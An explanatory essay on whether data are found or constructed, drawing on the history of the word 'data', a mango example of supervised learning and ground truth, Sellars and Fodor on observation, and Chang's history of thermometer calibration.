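# Whether data are found in the world or prepared by measurement, and what this means for machine learning

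## What is the dispute about?

Data are records from observation or measurement that someone uses as evidence or as input to a computer program that learns from examples. Historians, philosophers and machine-learning researchers disagree about where the content of these records comes from. On one view, the world already contains data, and a learning system needs only enough of them to find patterns it can reuse. On the opposing view, there are no data until someone has decided what to measure, how to measure it, and which categories to use. The disagreement matters in practice when a trained system fails on new cases. People often conclude that the right data were missing from its training. Those who hold the first view can easily reach that conclusion, while those who hold the second will also want to know how the data were made.

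### Things given and things taken

"Data" is the plural of the Latin *datum*, "a thing given". Early users of the word mostly meant something taken for granted in an argument, rather than something given by nature. Daniel Rosenberg (2013), in *Data before the Fact*, compares it with "fact", which comes from a verb meaning to do, and "evidence", which comes from a verb meaning to see. He writes that "False data is data nonetheless", because the parties to an argument can take something for granted whether or not it is true. A fact is something that happened or exists, so it stops being a fact if someone proves it false.

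Early uses of the word "data" followed Greek geometry, in which the data of a problem are the quantities given and the *quaesita* are the quantities sought. Theologians borrowed the usage. One early English example, a "heap of data" from 1646, is a list of religious propositions that the writer accepted for the sake of argument. In 1761 the experimenter Temple Henry Croker still complained that "Till Experimental Philosophy was introduced, All Science was founded upon Data". Croker meant unfounded assumptions, as Rosenberg (2018) explains in *Data as Word*, and wanted experiments to replace them. In 1775 Benjamin Franklin used the word much as people do now. He listed in a letter what Britain had spent on the war that year, how many Americans it had killed and how many American children had been born meanwhile, and joked that a mathematical friend could work out "from these data" the cost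 of conquering the whole country.

Rosenberg read some 2,300 uses of the English word "data" in a database of eighteenth-century books. The number of books containing it rose from 34 in the first decade of the century to 885 in the last. Mathematics and theology accounted for about 70 percent of the uses at the start and about 20 percent at the end, by which time medicine, finance, natural history and geography predominated. People had come to think of data as the result of an investigation rather than its premise. On Rosenberg's account, "data" still meant things given, but the kind of thing a writer could expect readers to grant had changed.

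Some scholars think the word "data" now misleads, and prefer *capta*, "things taken". The best-known advocate is Johanna Drucker, of the University of California, Los Angeles, who proposed in 2011 that humanities scholars should reconceive all data as capta. Her mailing-list message *Post #3 After critique and the politics of capta* (2016) illustrates the point with a classroom exercise. Students sit in a room and work out what in it they could turn into data. They might count chairs, log the temperature, or time how long each person speaks, and the list has no obvious end.

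Matthew Lavin (2021), in *Why Digital Humanists Should Emphasize Situated Data over Capta*, accepts that people take data but rejects the word *capta*. It has unwelcome associations, since it also means "captured" (Roman coins with the legend *Judaea capta* celebrated the conquest of Jerusalem). More importantly, "data" need not imply the naive view that Drucker attacks. Ephraim Chambers's *Cyclopædia* of 1728 already described data as quantities that people take for granted "for the Sake of a present Calculation", which makes their status provisional. Lavin would keep the word and insist on reporting who collected the data, under what conditions and with what choices. *Data, Capta and Constructa*, a 2022 conference abstract on machine learning, calls even "taken" too weak and proposes *constructa*, arguing that people manufacture datasets as they manufacture the rest of scientific knowledge.

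Lavin seems right about the words, but etymology cannot settle how much of a dataset comes from the world. Those who say data are constructed also make a stronger claim, about the world itself. Lisa Gitelman and Virginia Jackson (2013), introducing *"Raw Data" Is an Oxymoron*, write that we call data up out of an "otherwise undifferentiated blur". This goes well beyond saying that somebody chose what to record, since people can make that choice in a world that already contains differences. Much of the later argument depends on whether the world does already contain them.

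### A learner and some mangoes

*Supervised* learning matters most here. In it, a program receives examples with the right answers and produces a rule for new cases. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) illustrates this with mangoes at the market in Groningen, an example adapted from the papayas in a standard textbook, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014).

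Suppose a buyer wants to predict whether a mango is good from its colour and softness. Colour runs from 0 (dark green) to 1 (dark brown), and softness from 0 (rock hard) to 1 (mushy). The pair of numbers for one mango is an *instance*, which can be plotted as a point in a square. Its *label* is 1 if the mango is good and 0 if it is not. A *classifier* is a rule that assigns a label to every point in the square. For example, it might assign 1 to every point inside a certain rectangle and 0 to every point outside it.

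The buyer has bought and tasted some mangoes already. Those mangoes, each with its colour, softness and verdict, make up the *training set* $S$. A learning algorithm takes the training set and returns a classifier $h$. The *empirical error* of $h$ is the share of training mangoes that it gets wrong:

$$L_S(h) = \frac{\text{number of mangoes in } S \text{ that } h \text{ gets wrong}}{\text{number of mangoes in } S}$$

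If the buyer has tasted 20 mangoes and the rule gets 3 of them wrong, the empirical error is 0.15. But the buyer has eaten those 20 and cares about the next one. The quantity that matters is the *true risk*, the probability that the rule gets a randomly picked mango wrong:

$$L_D(h) = P_{(X,Y) \sim D}\,[\,h(X) \neq Y\,]$$

Here $X$ is the mango's colour and softness, $Y$ is its label, and $D$ is a probability distribution that fixes how often each combination of colour, softness and label occurs. The theory assumes that every mango, tasted or still to come, is an independent draw from the same $D$ (the "i.i.d." assumption, for "independent and identically distributed"). Nobody knows $D$, so the buyer can't calculate the true risk, but can estimate it by withholding some tasted mangoes from the learning algorithm as a *test set* and measuring the classifier's error on them. A classifier *generalises*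 if it does well on mangoes outside its training set.

Sterkenburg and colleagues describe the i.i.d. assumption as a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature, and some critics doubt that a true distribution exists at all in many settings. Even if one does exist, the assumption can fail. If the buyer's stall changes supplier, tomorrow's mangoes no longer come from the distribution that produced yesterday's, and a low error on the test set does not guarantee a low error on the new mangoes.

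A low empirical error is even less of a guarantee. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a rule that memorises the verdict on every fruit in the training set and calls any other fruit "not good". Its empirical error is zero. But colour and softness vary continuously, so a new mango will practically never match an old one exactly, and the rule will reject it. If half of all mangoes are good, the rule will be wrong about half the time. The usual remedy is to restrict in advance the rules that the algorithm may return, for instance to rectangles. This restriction is an *inductive bias*, which makes the learner prefer some patterns over others that fit the same records equally well. Some such bias is necessary because countless rules that fit the mangoes already tasted disagree about the next one. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David advise basing the restriction on prior knowledge of the problem.

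The buyer ends up with a pattern taken from old mangoes and applied to new ones. We can call this *templating* data, though the term is not established. To template data is to extract a reusable pattern from recorded cases and apply it to cases that nobody has judged yet.

### Who chose colour and softness?

All the mathematics above starts after somebody has chosen colour and softness as the features. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David say openly that this choice comes first, and their buyer makes it based on experience with other fruit.

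Colour is a questionable choice of feature for mangoes. The National Mango Board (2017), an American trade body, warns that red skin is not a reliable sign of maturity in some cultivars. The change in underlying colour from dark green towards yellow is also unreliable, because cultivars differ. The alternatives it lists include days since full bloom, flesh colour, and the fruit's shape and size. A shopper cannot see the flesh or look up the date of bloom, so what goes into an instance depends partly on what is easy to observe at a stall.

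Recording a single variable involves many further choices, as a working record sheet from the Australian Centre for International Agricultural Research (ACIAR, 2021) shows. The sheet offers five steps for skin colour, from all green to all yellow, with no step for red. For firmness the assessor presses the fruit, and one of the steps is flesh that deforms by 2–3 mm under moderate thumb pressure. Aroma runs from "dislike extremely" to "like extremely", so the score depends on the assessor as well as the fruit. The Groningen buyer's colour scale ended in dark brown and this one ends in yellow, so the same mango would be recorded differently on each.

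In the market example, the buyer's own taste decides which fruit counts as "good". Specialists have had no agreed standard either. Resende Nassur, González Moscoso and colleagues (2015) noted that nobody had clearly defined the ideal stage of ripeness, and tested three cultivars at three levels of firmness to define one. An exporter whose fruit must survive a week in transit would presumably want a different label from someone buying fruit to eat tonight.

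Machine-learning researchers call the labels that they treat as correct the *ground truth*. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that people construct every ground truth, and that different choices would have produced a different one. One of their cases is a widely used dataset of mushrooms, with labels taken from a field guide. It has two classes, edible and poisonous, and includes mushrooms of unknown edibility under "poisonous", which is sensible for deciding what to eat. But the dataset does not preserve which mushrooms these were, and researchers have treated the two classes as the truth ever since. Another case is a catalogue of fresh impact craters on Mars. A crater counts as fresh only if an earlier image shows the same spot without it, so a crater that formed last year where no spacecraft had taken pictures before would probably be labelled "not fresh".

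### Three questions

Arguments about whether data are found or made tend to run three questions together.

The world does not seem to come divided into records. Mangoes are the strongest case for thinking it does, because they hang on the tree as separate objects. But a record also needs variables, a scale for each variable and a moment of measurement. A mango softens over days, and an assessor could record it once or every hour. The surface of Mars isn't even divided into separate objects. The camera determines the size of a pixel, and an investigator decides how many kinds of terrain there are.

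**Does the pattern that a learner finds exist before anyone records it?** For mangoes, it seems to. As a mango ripens, its starch turns to sugar and its acidity falls, according to *Maturity and Quality*, a UC Davis guide to handling the fruit after harvest. The fruit also softens as it ripens, so softness and sweetness go together whether or not anyone records them. A classifier that predicts a good mango from its softness relies on that connection.

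These two answers are compatible. The regularity is in the fruit, and people decide how to record it. So the pattern need not be artificial just because people made the records, but people still have to do the work of recording it. A sheet with columns only for crate number and packing date could leave out the link between softness and sweetness entirely.

Patterns can also be partly found and partly prepared, as in the mushroom data. A learner trained on those labels learns which features go with "poisonous, or of unknown edibility". Part of that pattern comes from which mushrooms are toxic. The rest depends on what experts knew when they wrote the field guide and on a cautious decision to group the doubtful cases with the poisonous ones, and nobody could learn it by examining mushrooms in a wood.

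**Does a learner's success or failure come from the world, from the preparation of the data or from the learner?** Högberg and colleagues describe a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74 percent accuracy. The researchers then regrouped the pixels into 5 coarser types, and a newly trained classifier reached 92 percent, although neither Mars nor the pixels had changed. Whether the second model is better depends on its use, since people choosing a landing site for a rover may need distinctions that the coarser scheme omits.

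Failures are harder to trace, because different causes can produce the same bad results. Suppose the buyer's rule starts picking bad mangoes. The stall may have switched to a cultivar whose skin stays green when ripe, the buyer may have had a cold while tasting the training mangoes and labelled them wrongly, or the algorithm may be the one that memorises. In each case somebody might say that the rule needed more data. More mangoes from the old supplier would provide no information about the new cultivar, though mangoes from the new supplier might. Tasting more mangoes with the same cold would add more wrong labels. The memorising rule would still be wrong about half of all new mangoes after training on a million more.

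## Can anything in observation be simply given?

People chose the steps on a mango colour chart, but one can still think that something came before the chart, because the fruit looked yellow to the assessor and nobody chose that. If any data are literally given, the look of the fruit seems the best candidate. Philosophers use *the given* for a supposed content of experience that justifies beliefs without depending on concepts or on anything the person already knows. Many doubt that anything fits the whole description, though they disagree about which part to drop.

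### Why a foundation seemed necessary

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis set out an influential version of the idea in *Mind and the World-Order* (1929). He divided experience into the data presented to the mind and the interpretation the mind brings to them. For example, he could call the fountain pen in his hand a pen because he wanted to write, a cylinder if he was explaining geometry, or a poor buy if he regretted the money. None of these descriptions changed what he saw and felt, which was the given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis* splits the interpretation into an act of interpreting and the concept that the person uses. Unlike the given, the concepts are negotiable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis (1883—1964)*, Lewis thought that they come from a person's social heritage and interests, and that people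 choose among them on practical grounds.

The need for a given comes from a regress of justification. Suppose a buyer believes that a mango is ripe because it is soft, and believes that it is soft because it yielded under a thumb. If each belief rests on another, the chain must go on forever, circle back on itself, or stop. If it stops at an unsupported belief, the whole chain looks arbitrary. The given would let the chain stop without being arbitrary, because it would support beliefs and need no support itself. Lewis thought that without it, knowledge would have no content and nothing to be true to. He later argued that nothing could even be probable unless something was certain.

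Lewis also saw that anyone who describes the given uses concepts, and so interprets it. Even calling the fruit "yellow" groups it with lemons and separates it from limes. If nobody can state what is given without adding to it, it is hard to see how the given could count for or against any particular belief.

### Three propositions that cannot all be true

In his London lectures of March 1956, *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, Wilfrid Sellars attacked the whole idea of givenness, beginning with theories of sense-data. A sense-datum, or "sense content", is something like a red patch in someone's visual field, which may be there even when no red object is. These theories were attractive because sensations seemed safe from error. Someone who seems to see a red triangle may be wrong about the object, but it makes no sense to call the sensation itself mistaken. Sellars replied that if a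 sensation cannot be false, it cannot be true either, so being safe from error does not make it knowledge.

Classical sense-datum theorists, he argued, held three things:

- A. If someone senses a red sense content, that person knows, without inferring it, that the content is red.
- B. Nobody has to learn to sense sense contents.
- C. People do have to learn to know facts of the form "x is so-and-so".

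If A, B and C were all true, a newborn baby could already sense a red patch (B) and would therefore know that the patch is red (A). But knowing that something is red involves classing it with other red things, which nobody can do without learning (C). Any two of the propositions therefore rule out the third.

A theorist who gives up A can still accept that sensations exist, and even that nobody could know an apple is red without them. But sensing is then no longer a kind of knowing, so it cannot be the foundation of knowledge. Giving up B means that people must learn to sense, which separates sense-data from the itches, tickles and afterimages that made them seem familiar. Giving up C means accepting an unlearned ability to classify, but empiricists had mostly held that all classification is learned.

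The triad works best against empiricists. A philosopher who thinks people are born with some ability to classify can easily reject C, and Sellars offers little against this except that it conflicts with the empiricist tradition. His later argument is harder to avoid because it applies whether the ability is innate or acquired.

### What a speaker has to know

Suppose someone looks at a mango and says "This is green". Sellars agreed that such reports are not inferred from anything, but he asked where their authority comes from. One simple answer is that the speaker works like a thermometer. English speakers tend to say "This is green" when they are looking at something green in standard conditions, and not otherwise, so a listener can infer from the words that something green is there.

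Sellars accepted that a report such as "This is green" has authority because such reports are reliable signs of green things in standard conditions. But a thermometer is also reliable, and it does not know the temperature. He argued that a report expresses knowledge only if the speaker also recognises its authority, which requires knowing that such reports are reliable. So nobody can know by looking that a mango is green without already knowing something general, for instance about lighting.

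This seems to make a first observation impossible. People presumably learn that their reports are reliable from earlier observations, which would have required earlier general knowledge, and so on. Sellars answered that a child can say "green" in front of green things for years before the word expresses knowledge. Once the child understands enough, they can use their memories of those occasions as evidence that their reports are reliable. They must by then know that those things happened, even if they didn't know it at the time. This kind of remembering is unusual, but adults seem capable of it. For example, someone can picture the street where they grew up and realise only now that the houses were Victorian.

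Philosophers often put the case against the given as a dilemma. If what is given has no conceptual content, it cannot be true or conflict with a statement. A bare sensation may therefore cause the belief that the mango is green, but it does not justify it. If what is given does have conceptual content, as an experience *that the mango is green* would, it can justify the belief. But having the experience requires a concept of green, and relying on it requires knowing the conditions in which things look the colour they are. On this argument, nothing can both justify beliefs and be independent of concepts and other knowledge, as Lewis wanted the given to be.

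This argument seems strong to me, and it is narrower than it may sound. Sellars did not conclude that knowledge has no foundation. In his view, observation reports are the evidence for general claims, but the reports are credible only because of other general claims we accept. He thought science rational because it "can put any claim in jeopardy, though not all at once". An observation can overturn a theory, but we may reject the observation itself if we discover that the lighting was misleading.

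### Defences of the given

In *The Given* (2013), Tim Crane takes up Lewis's problem that any description of the given interprets it, and argues that this is no reason to deny that the given exists. That seems right, just as a valley exists even though nobody can photograph it without choosing an angle. But Sellars's objection was that a sensation could not, by itself, justify a belief, not that people have no sensations.

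Richard Fumerton and other philosophers who appeal to "acquaintance" also defend the justification. On Fumerton's account, a person in pain can be directly aware of the pain, of the thought "I am in pain", and of the fit between them, and someone aware of all three needs no further reason for the belief. A critic will ask whether awareness of the fit is itself a judgement. If it is, the dilemma returns. Even if the account works for pain, it would justify little beyond beliefs about one's own experience. A person might be certain in this way of how a mango looks, but not of its colour, and still less of its firmness on a numbered scale.

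*Reliabilists* hold that a belief can count as knowledge because a reliable process produced it, even if the believer doesn't know that the process is reliable. They therefore reject the requirement that speakers recognise the authority of their own reports. They have a good case, since a toddler seems to know that there is a biscuit on the table without having any views about whether her perception is reliable. But people who use someone else's observations usually need background knowledge, even if the observer can know things without it. For example, a scientist who treats the toddler's reports as data needs to know when those reports are reliable.

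John McDowell (2019), in *Why is Sellars's essay called "Empiricism and the philosophy of mind"?*, argues that Sellars's essay attacks only *traditional* empiricism, on which experience yields knowledge that presupposes no other empirical knowledge. He thinks Sellars wanted to rescue a better kind. McDowell had developed his own version in *Mind and World* (1994). There he agreed that a bare sensation cannot justify anything, but rejected the view that only beliefs can justify beliefs, because it leaves nothing outside a person's thinking to constrain it. He proposed instead that experience already has conceptual content, although the perceiver does nothing to put it there. Someone looking at a fruit stall, for example, finds that a mango looks yellow. They have not yet judged that it is yellow, and may decide that the lamp is misleading. But their experience can be a reason for the judgement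 because it has the content "that mango is yellow". They receive this content from the world, and can do so only because they already have the concepts.

One objection is that people can distinguish far more shades than they have words for. McDowell answered that they can form a concept on the spot by thinking "that shade". Babies and animals are a harder case, since they can see but presumably have few concepts or none. He held that their sensitivity to their surroundings differs in kind from adult human experience, which many philosophers find hard to accept. Still, his position shows that one can deny that observations justify themselves and still hold that the world constrains what observers can justifiably believe.

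### What a physicist sees

Philosophers of science reached similar doubts by another route. Pierre Duhem, in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), imagined a visitor to a laboratory who watches a small iron bar swing. A mirror on the bar reflects a spot of light onto a scale, and an experimenter follows the spot. The experimenter tells the visitor that he is measuring the electrical resistance of a coil. The visitor can see the bar and the light but not the resistance. The experimenter uses a good deal of electrical theory to infer the resistance from the light, and an error in that theory could make the measurement wrong.

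Norwood Russell Hanson went further in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958). He claimed that infants and laymen looking at an X-ray tube "cannot see what the physicist sees". He also asked whether Tycho Brahe, who thought the sun moved round the earth, and Johannes Kepler, who thought the earth moved round the sun, saw the same thing at dawn. Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), suspected that "something like a paradigm is prerequisite to perception itself". A paradigm here includes the theories, standard problems and practical skills that scientists absorb in training. If rival paradigms make scientists see different things, it is unclear how observation could decide between the paradigms. According to Votsis's *Perception and Observation Unladened*, this idea became the main starting point for the claim that rival theories are "incommensurable", or lack a common measure.

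All this is called *theory-ladenness*, the dependence of observations on prior concepts, assumptions or theories. The term covers effects of very different strength. In *Two Dimensions of Perceptual Theory Ladenness*, Ishida and Tsugita separate effects on perceptual judgement from effects on perceptual experience. Effects on attention also deserve separate treatment.

Few people dispute that theories direct attention. In Drucker's classroom exercise, a student with a theory about who dominates discussions would time the speakers and might never notice that half the chairs were broken. But deciding to count the chairs does not determine how many there are.

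Theories also shape reports, as Duhem's experimenter shows. Jerry Fodor's *Observation Reconsidered* (1984) defends theory-neutral observation but concedes this point. Psychologists say they observe reaction times because they assume the clock works. If it might be broken, it is no longer clear that they have observed any. In this everyday scientific sense, what counts as an observation depends on what the experiment assumes. The real controversy is over whether a theory can change how things look.

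### Lines that go on looking unequal

Fodor's main evidence was the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two lines are equally long, but the one with fins that open outwards looks longer than the one with arrowheads that fold back over the line. On a common explanation, the visual system treats the line with arrowheads as the near edge of a building and the line with fins as the far corner of a room. If two lines cast images of the same size on the retina, the one further away must be longer, so the line with fins looks longer.

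On this explanation, perception involves something like inference from background information. Psychologists of the "New Look" school had argued for this, and philosophers had concluded that a scientist's theories must affect what the scientist sees. Fodor thought they had drawn this conclusion too quickly. Most people who have met the illusion before know that the lines are equal, but the lines still look unequal to them. If background knowledge shapes perception, why doesn't knowing that the lines are equal change how they look?

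Fodor answered that perceptual systems draw inferences but are *encapsulated*, meaning that they have access to only a small part of what a person knows. Speech is another example. Nouns have no special sound, so picking them out must require knowledge of the language. But people can still understand a line from *Winnie-the-Pooh* in the middle of a philosophy lecture, which suggests that they do not just hear what they expect. Fodor also distinguished how things look from what people end up believing. Someone who knows the illusion does not believe that the lines differ, because beliefs can draw on everything the person knows. So on his account observation is fallible, but two scientists with rival theories can look at the same result and both see that a prediction has failed.

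Edward (2011) points out in *Theory-Laden Experience and Illusions* that the argument from persistent illusions assumes a theory could affect the experience only by making the illusion go away. A theory might affect it in some other way. The persistence of one illusion also doesn't show that the rest of vision is equally resistant to theory.

### Shared assumptions and trained ears

Paul Churchland (1988), in *Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality*, replied that encapsulation would not make observation neutral even if it were real. In the sense that matters for the foundations of knowledge, an observation is neutral only if its truth does not depend on any general empirical assumption. Building the same assumptions into everyone makes people agree without making the assumptions true. He called the result "a universal dogmatism". This seems right, and it also answers the philosopher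 who escaped the triad by making classification innate, because an inborn assumption about corners can be as wrong as an acquired one.

Fodor (1988), in *A Reply to Churchland's "Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality"*, said that he had never promised a guarantee of truth. He wanted to explain how people with different theories can agree on what they observe. The assumptions built into vision concern such things as how solid objects project onto the retina, and very few scientific disputes depend on them. The two men were partly defending different claims. Churchland was right that agreement is no foundation, but scientists can settle most disputes without one, as Fodor argued.

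They also disagreed about the facts. Churchland cited people who wear lenses that turn the visual world upside down. Knowing about the lenses does not help, but after the wearers have moved about and handled things for a week or so, the world reportedly stops looking inverted. When the lenses come off, they are briefly disoriented again. Fodor replied that growing animals must keep recalibrating the link between eye and hand, so we should expect vision to be flexible here. Animals hardly adapt when experimenters wheel them about instead of letting them move themselves. Fodor asked for a case where learning something like physics had changed how things look, and doubted that there were any.

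Fodor and Churchland also disagreed about ambiguous figures. Viewers can make the duck-rabbit drawing switch between a duck and a rabbit, and Churchland took this as a case of thought controlling vision. Fodor answered that viewers switch it by changing where they look. Similarly, a man can raise his heart rate by touching his toes a hundred times, but that does not mean his heart responds to his opinions. Fodor admitted that attention is a "wild card", though he thought that people who attend to the same thing will probably see the same thing.

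Churchland's best examples do not depend on changing vision or hearing at all. Someone with musical training can hear a chord as a diminished seventh, and a listener could learn to hear pitches as frequencies. Suppose that a car's hum is at middle C (262 hertz) as it approaches and at the A below (220 hertz) as it drives away. If $v$ is the car's speed and $c$ the speed of sound, then

$$\frac{v}{c} = \frac{262 - 220}{262 + 220} \approx 0.09$$

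Sound travels at about 740 miles per hour, so the car is moving at about 65. A practised listener could work this out without seeing the car. Fodor objected that such a person may hear exactly what everyone else hears and have only learned a better way to label it.

Churchland imagined a community brought up on the old theory that heat is a fluid called caloric. When its members touch a kettle, they judge at once that it has a high caloric pressure. Churchland took this to show that an immediate observation can be loaded with a false theory. Fodor again objected that the theory affected only how they describe the experience. Even if he was right, the distinction does little to help anyone who works with records, because a database compiled by this community would contain pressures of a fluid that does not exist. Those entries might still track temperature very well, and a careful reader could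 convert them.

### Later evidence

Since then psychologists have reported many effects of thought on perception. Firestone and Scholl, in *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016), counted more than 175 papers since 1995, including reports that desirable objects look closer and that hills look steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks. They concluded that none gave compelling evidence that beliefs or desires change visual processing. Some apparent effects change only what reaches the eye, as closing one's eyes does. Others reflect familiarity rather than knowledge. The visual system tends to pick out the familiar profile of a woman as a figure against a background, but the effect disappears when the profile is upside down, even if people know what it is. If knowledge caused the effect, it should persist when the profile is upside down. The backpack result may reflect what people report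 rather than what they see, because someone who guesses the point of the experiment may give a higher number for a hill that looks no steeper.

In the 1960s, researchers showed the Müller-Lyer illusion to members of over a dozen societies. Students in Illinois saw a large difference between the lines, while San hunter-gatherers in southern Africa seemed to see little or none. One explanation was that people learn the illusion by growing up around the square corners of carpentered buildings. McCauley and Henrich (2006), in *Susceptibility to the Muller-Lyer Illusion*, brought these findings into the dispute over Fodor's argument. If the findings hold up, his favourite example of rigid perception is partly a product of upbringing.

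In *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, Amir and Firestone (2025) argue that this explanation is almost certainly false. Other animals experience the illusion, it occurs by touch and with curves instead of straight lines, and people born blind experience it after surgeons restore their sight. The cross-cultural record is also inconsistent. In the early 1900s, the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers found a stronger illusion among two forest peoples in southern India than among the English. Culture may matter for other figures, since researchers have reported large differences on several of them between British and American city-dwellers and people in Namibia. But evidence that years of visual experience in a village affect how people see would not show that accepting a scientific theory does.

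If the Müller-Lyer bias is innate, Churchland loses his argument that the illusion comes from training, but he gains an example for his other point. Humans would be born with a tendency to see two equal lines as unequal, so their agreement would not be evidence about the lines. People learned that the lines are equal by measuring them.

In *Taking rationalism seriously* (Meaningness), David Chapman makes a related argument for people in technical work. He writes that rationalist theories assume perception "delivers an objective description of the world to rationality", but that perception cannot do this and does not try. He connects this to nebulosity, his term for the world's inherent fuzziness, which leaves objects without objective boundaries. Chapman is right that perception doesn't give reasoning a finished description to work on. But someone who needs concepts to describe what they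 see may still have no control over what they see.

In a 1949 experiment that Kuhn later used, Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed playing cards to people, including a few impossible ones such as a red six of spades. After a short glimpse, people identified the impossible cards as ordinary ones without hesitation, as if they had seen what they expected. With longer glimpses they grew uneasy, and some felt that something was wrong but could not tell what. Most eventually saw that the spades were red, though nothing they knew about playing cards had led them to expect it.

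## How does measurement turn events into data?

Nobody can tell that lead melts at 327.5 °C just by looking. Most scientific data come from instruments that somebody had to build and calibrate before there was a number to write down. Temperature is a good case to study because people had to learn to measure it without any thermometer they could trust. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang reconstructed how they did it.

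### The circle in a thermometer

An ordinary thermometer shows how far a fluid has risen in a tube. To convert that height to a temperature, the user needs a law that links the two, but testing the law seems to require already knowing temperatures. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on Chang's book, describes the general problem. We want to know a quantity $X$ that we cannot observe, so we infer it from a quantity $Y$ that we can, using a function $f$ such that $X = f(Y)$. To check $f$, we would have to compare values of $Y$ with values of $X$, but we have no values of $X$ until we have $f$.

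In practice, instrument makers assumed an answer. They marked the height of the fluid in melting ice, $h_0$, and in boiling water, $h_{100}$, and divided the distance between the marks into equal degrees. The temperature at any height $h$ is then

$$t = 100 \times \frac{h - h_0}{h_{100} - h_0}$$

This relies on two assumptions, both of which caused problems. The first is that ice always melts at one temperature and water always boils at another. The second is that the fluid expands by the same amount with each degree in between.

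### The trouble with boiling water

Thermometer makers could test a fixed point without knowing any temperatures by using a *thermoscope*, a tube of fluid with no numbers on it. If the fluid stops at the same mark whenever someone puts the tube in melting ice, that is a reason to think melting ice is always equally hot. The test requires only that the fluid stand higher when it is hotter, no matter how much higher.

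People first trusted thermoscopes because they mostly agreed with what hands could feel. They could then use thermoscopes to correct their sense of touch. Someone who moves one hand from hot water and the other from cold water into the same lukewarm bowl will feel two different temperatures, while a thermoscope will show only one. Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*. People use the standard they have to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the first.

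The fixed points that early thermometer makers proposed included melting butter, the greatest heat of summer and the cellars of the Paris Observatory, according to NYU's notes. Even the boiling point of water, which seems a much safer choice, differed by several degrees Fahrenheit among the best thermometers in 1776, and the Royal Society appointed a committee to resolve the discrepancy (Granados Mateo, 2026, *How scientists made temperature measurable*). Air pressure explained part of the differences in the readings, so the committee recommended a standard pressure. The way the water boiled also seemed to matter.

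Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, suspected that dissolved air was making water bubble before it truly boiled. He spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive the air out. The water then reached 112.2 °C before it boiled explosively. Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found in 1812 that the vessel mattered too, since water that boiled at 100 °C in metal boiled at 101.232 °C in glass. By 1869 Georg Krebs had heated liquid water to 200 °C.

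Henry Cavendish had recommended holding the thermometer in the steam instead of the water, and this worked well. François Marcet found in 1842 that when water boiled at over 105 °C, the steam above it was only a few tenths of a degree over 100. But around 1880, John Aitken found that steam could cool below its usual temperature without condensing if the air contained no dust. The steam point had seemed fixed because air is almost always dusty and nobody had thought to filter it.

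Chang concluded that if nature does not supply good fixed points, "they must be manufactured". This fairly describes the closed vessels and the standard pressure. But the committee only chose the conditions, and then had to find out whether steam was steady in them. No amount of care would have made the greatest heat of summer steady enough to serve as a fixed point.

### Which fluid is right?

Thermometers that shared both fixed points still disagreed between them. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, one filled with alcohol reads 44 and one filled with water reads 26:

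| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

At most one of these fluids can expand evenly with temperature. De Luc tried to find out which by mixing hot and cold water. On his scale, water froze at 0 and boiled at 80, so equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should end up at 40. In such a mixture, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2. De Luc wrote that nature had surely given us mercury "for making thermometers!"

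His method assumes that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat whether the water is cold or hot. John Dalton denied this and thought the mixture would be hotter than halfway. René-Just Haüy's different theory of heat implied that it would be cooler. To settle the matter, someone would have had to measure how much heat water absorbs per degree, which requires a thermometer.

Pierre-Simon Laplace tried theory instead. In 1821 he treated heat as a fluid, caloric, whose particles repel each other. Suppose that a gas has density $\rho$ and that each of its molecules holds an amount $c$ of free caloric. Laplace argued that its pressure is $P = K_1\rho^2c^2$ and its temperature is $T = K_2\rho c^2$, where $K_1$ and $K_2$ are constants. Dividing the first equation by the second removes the caloric:

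$$P = \frac{K_1}{K_2}\,\rho T$$

Laplace's caloric theory implied that the volume of a gas at constant pressure is proportional to its temperature, so air thermometers would be right. Physicists still use a relation of this form for ideal gases, but Laplace derived it by assuming caloric, which does not exist, and his readers had no independent way to check the result.

In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault set a more modest test, which Chang calls *comparability*. A type of thermometer can't be giving the true temperature if two of them give different readings in the same place. Regnault therefore varied things that should make no difference. He put mercury in different kinds of glass, and where an air thermometer showed 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of one kind of crystal read 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass read 354. He then filled air thermometers with air at different densities,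 and their readings differed by at most 0.29 degrees up to about 340 °C. Thermometers filled with another gas differed from air thermometers by nearly 3 degrees, so gases in general failed the test. From then on Regnault used only air thermometers above 100 °C.

He still relied on some earlier instruments, using mercury thermometers to measure the air temperature in some of the apparatus's thin connecting tubes. Chang thinks this was legitimate, partly because the tubes held so little air that an error there would hardly affect the result. The test also assumes that a real property has only one value in a given situation. Chang doubts that logic or experience can prove this, but without this assumption nobody would mind if two thermometers disagreed.

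Comparability also leaves the spacing of the degrees open. If someone relabeled every air thermometer so that the old reading $t$ became $t^2/100$, ice would still melt at 0 and water would still boil at 100, but the old 50 would become 25. Hotter things would still get higher numbers, and any two thermometers that agreed before would still agree, so Regnault's test would give the same result for both scales. Tal (2013) explains in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* that Ernst Mach held there is no fact about which fluid expands most evenly until people choose a standard fluid. Mach seems to have been right about the spacing.

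William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, eventually gave physicists a reason to prefer one spacing. He used the theory of heat engines to define temperature independently of any particular fluid, and his experiments with James Joule connected the definition to real gas thermometers. People could still use the squared scale, but it would make the laws much clumsier. They could not, however, choose whether mercury readings would depend on the glass, or whether air readings would barely depend on the density.

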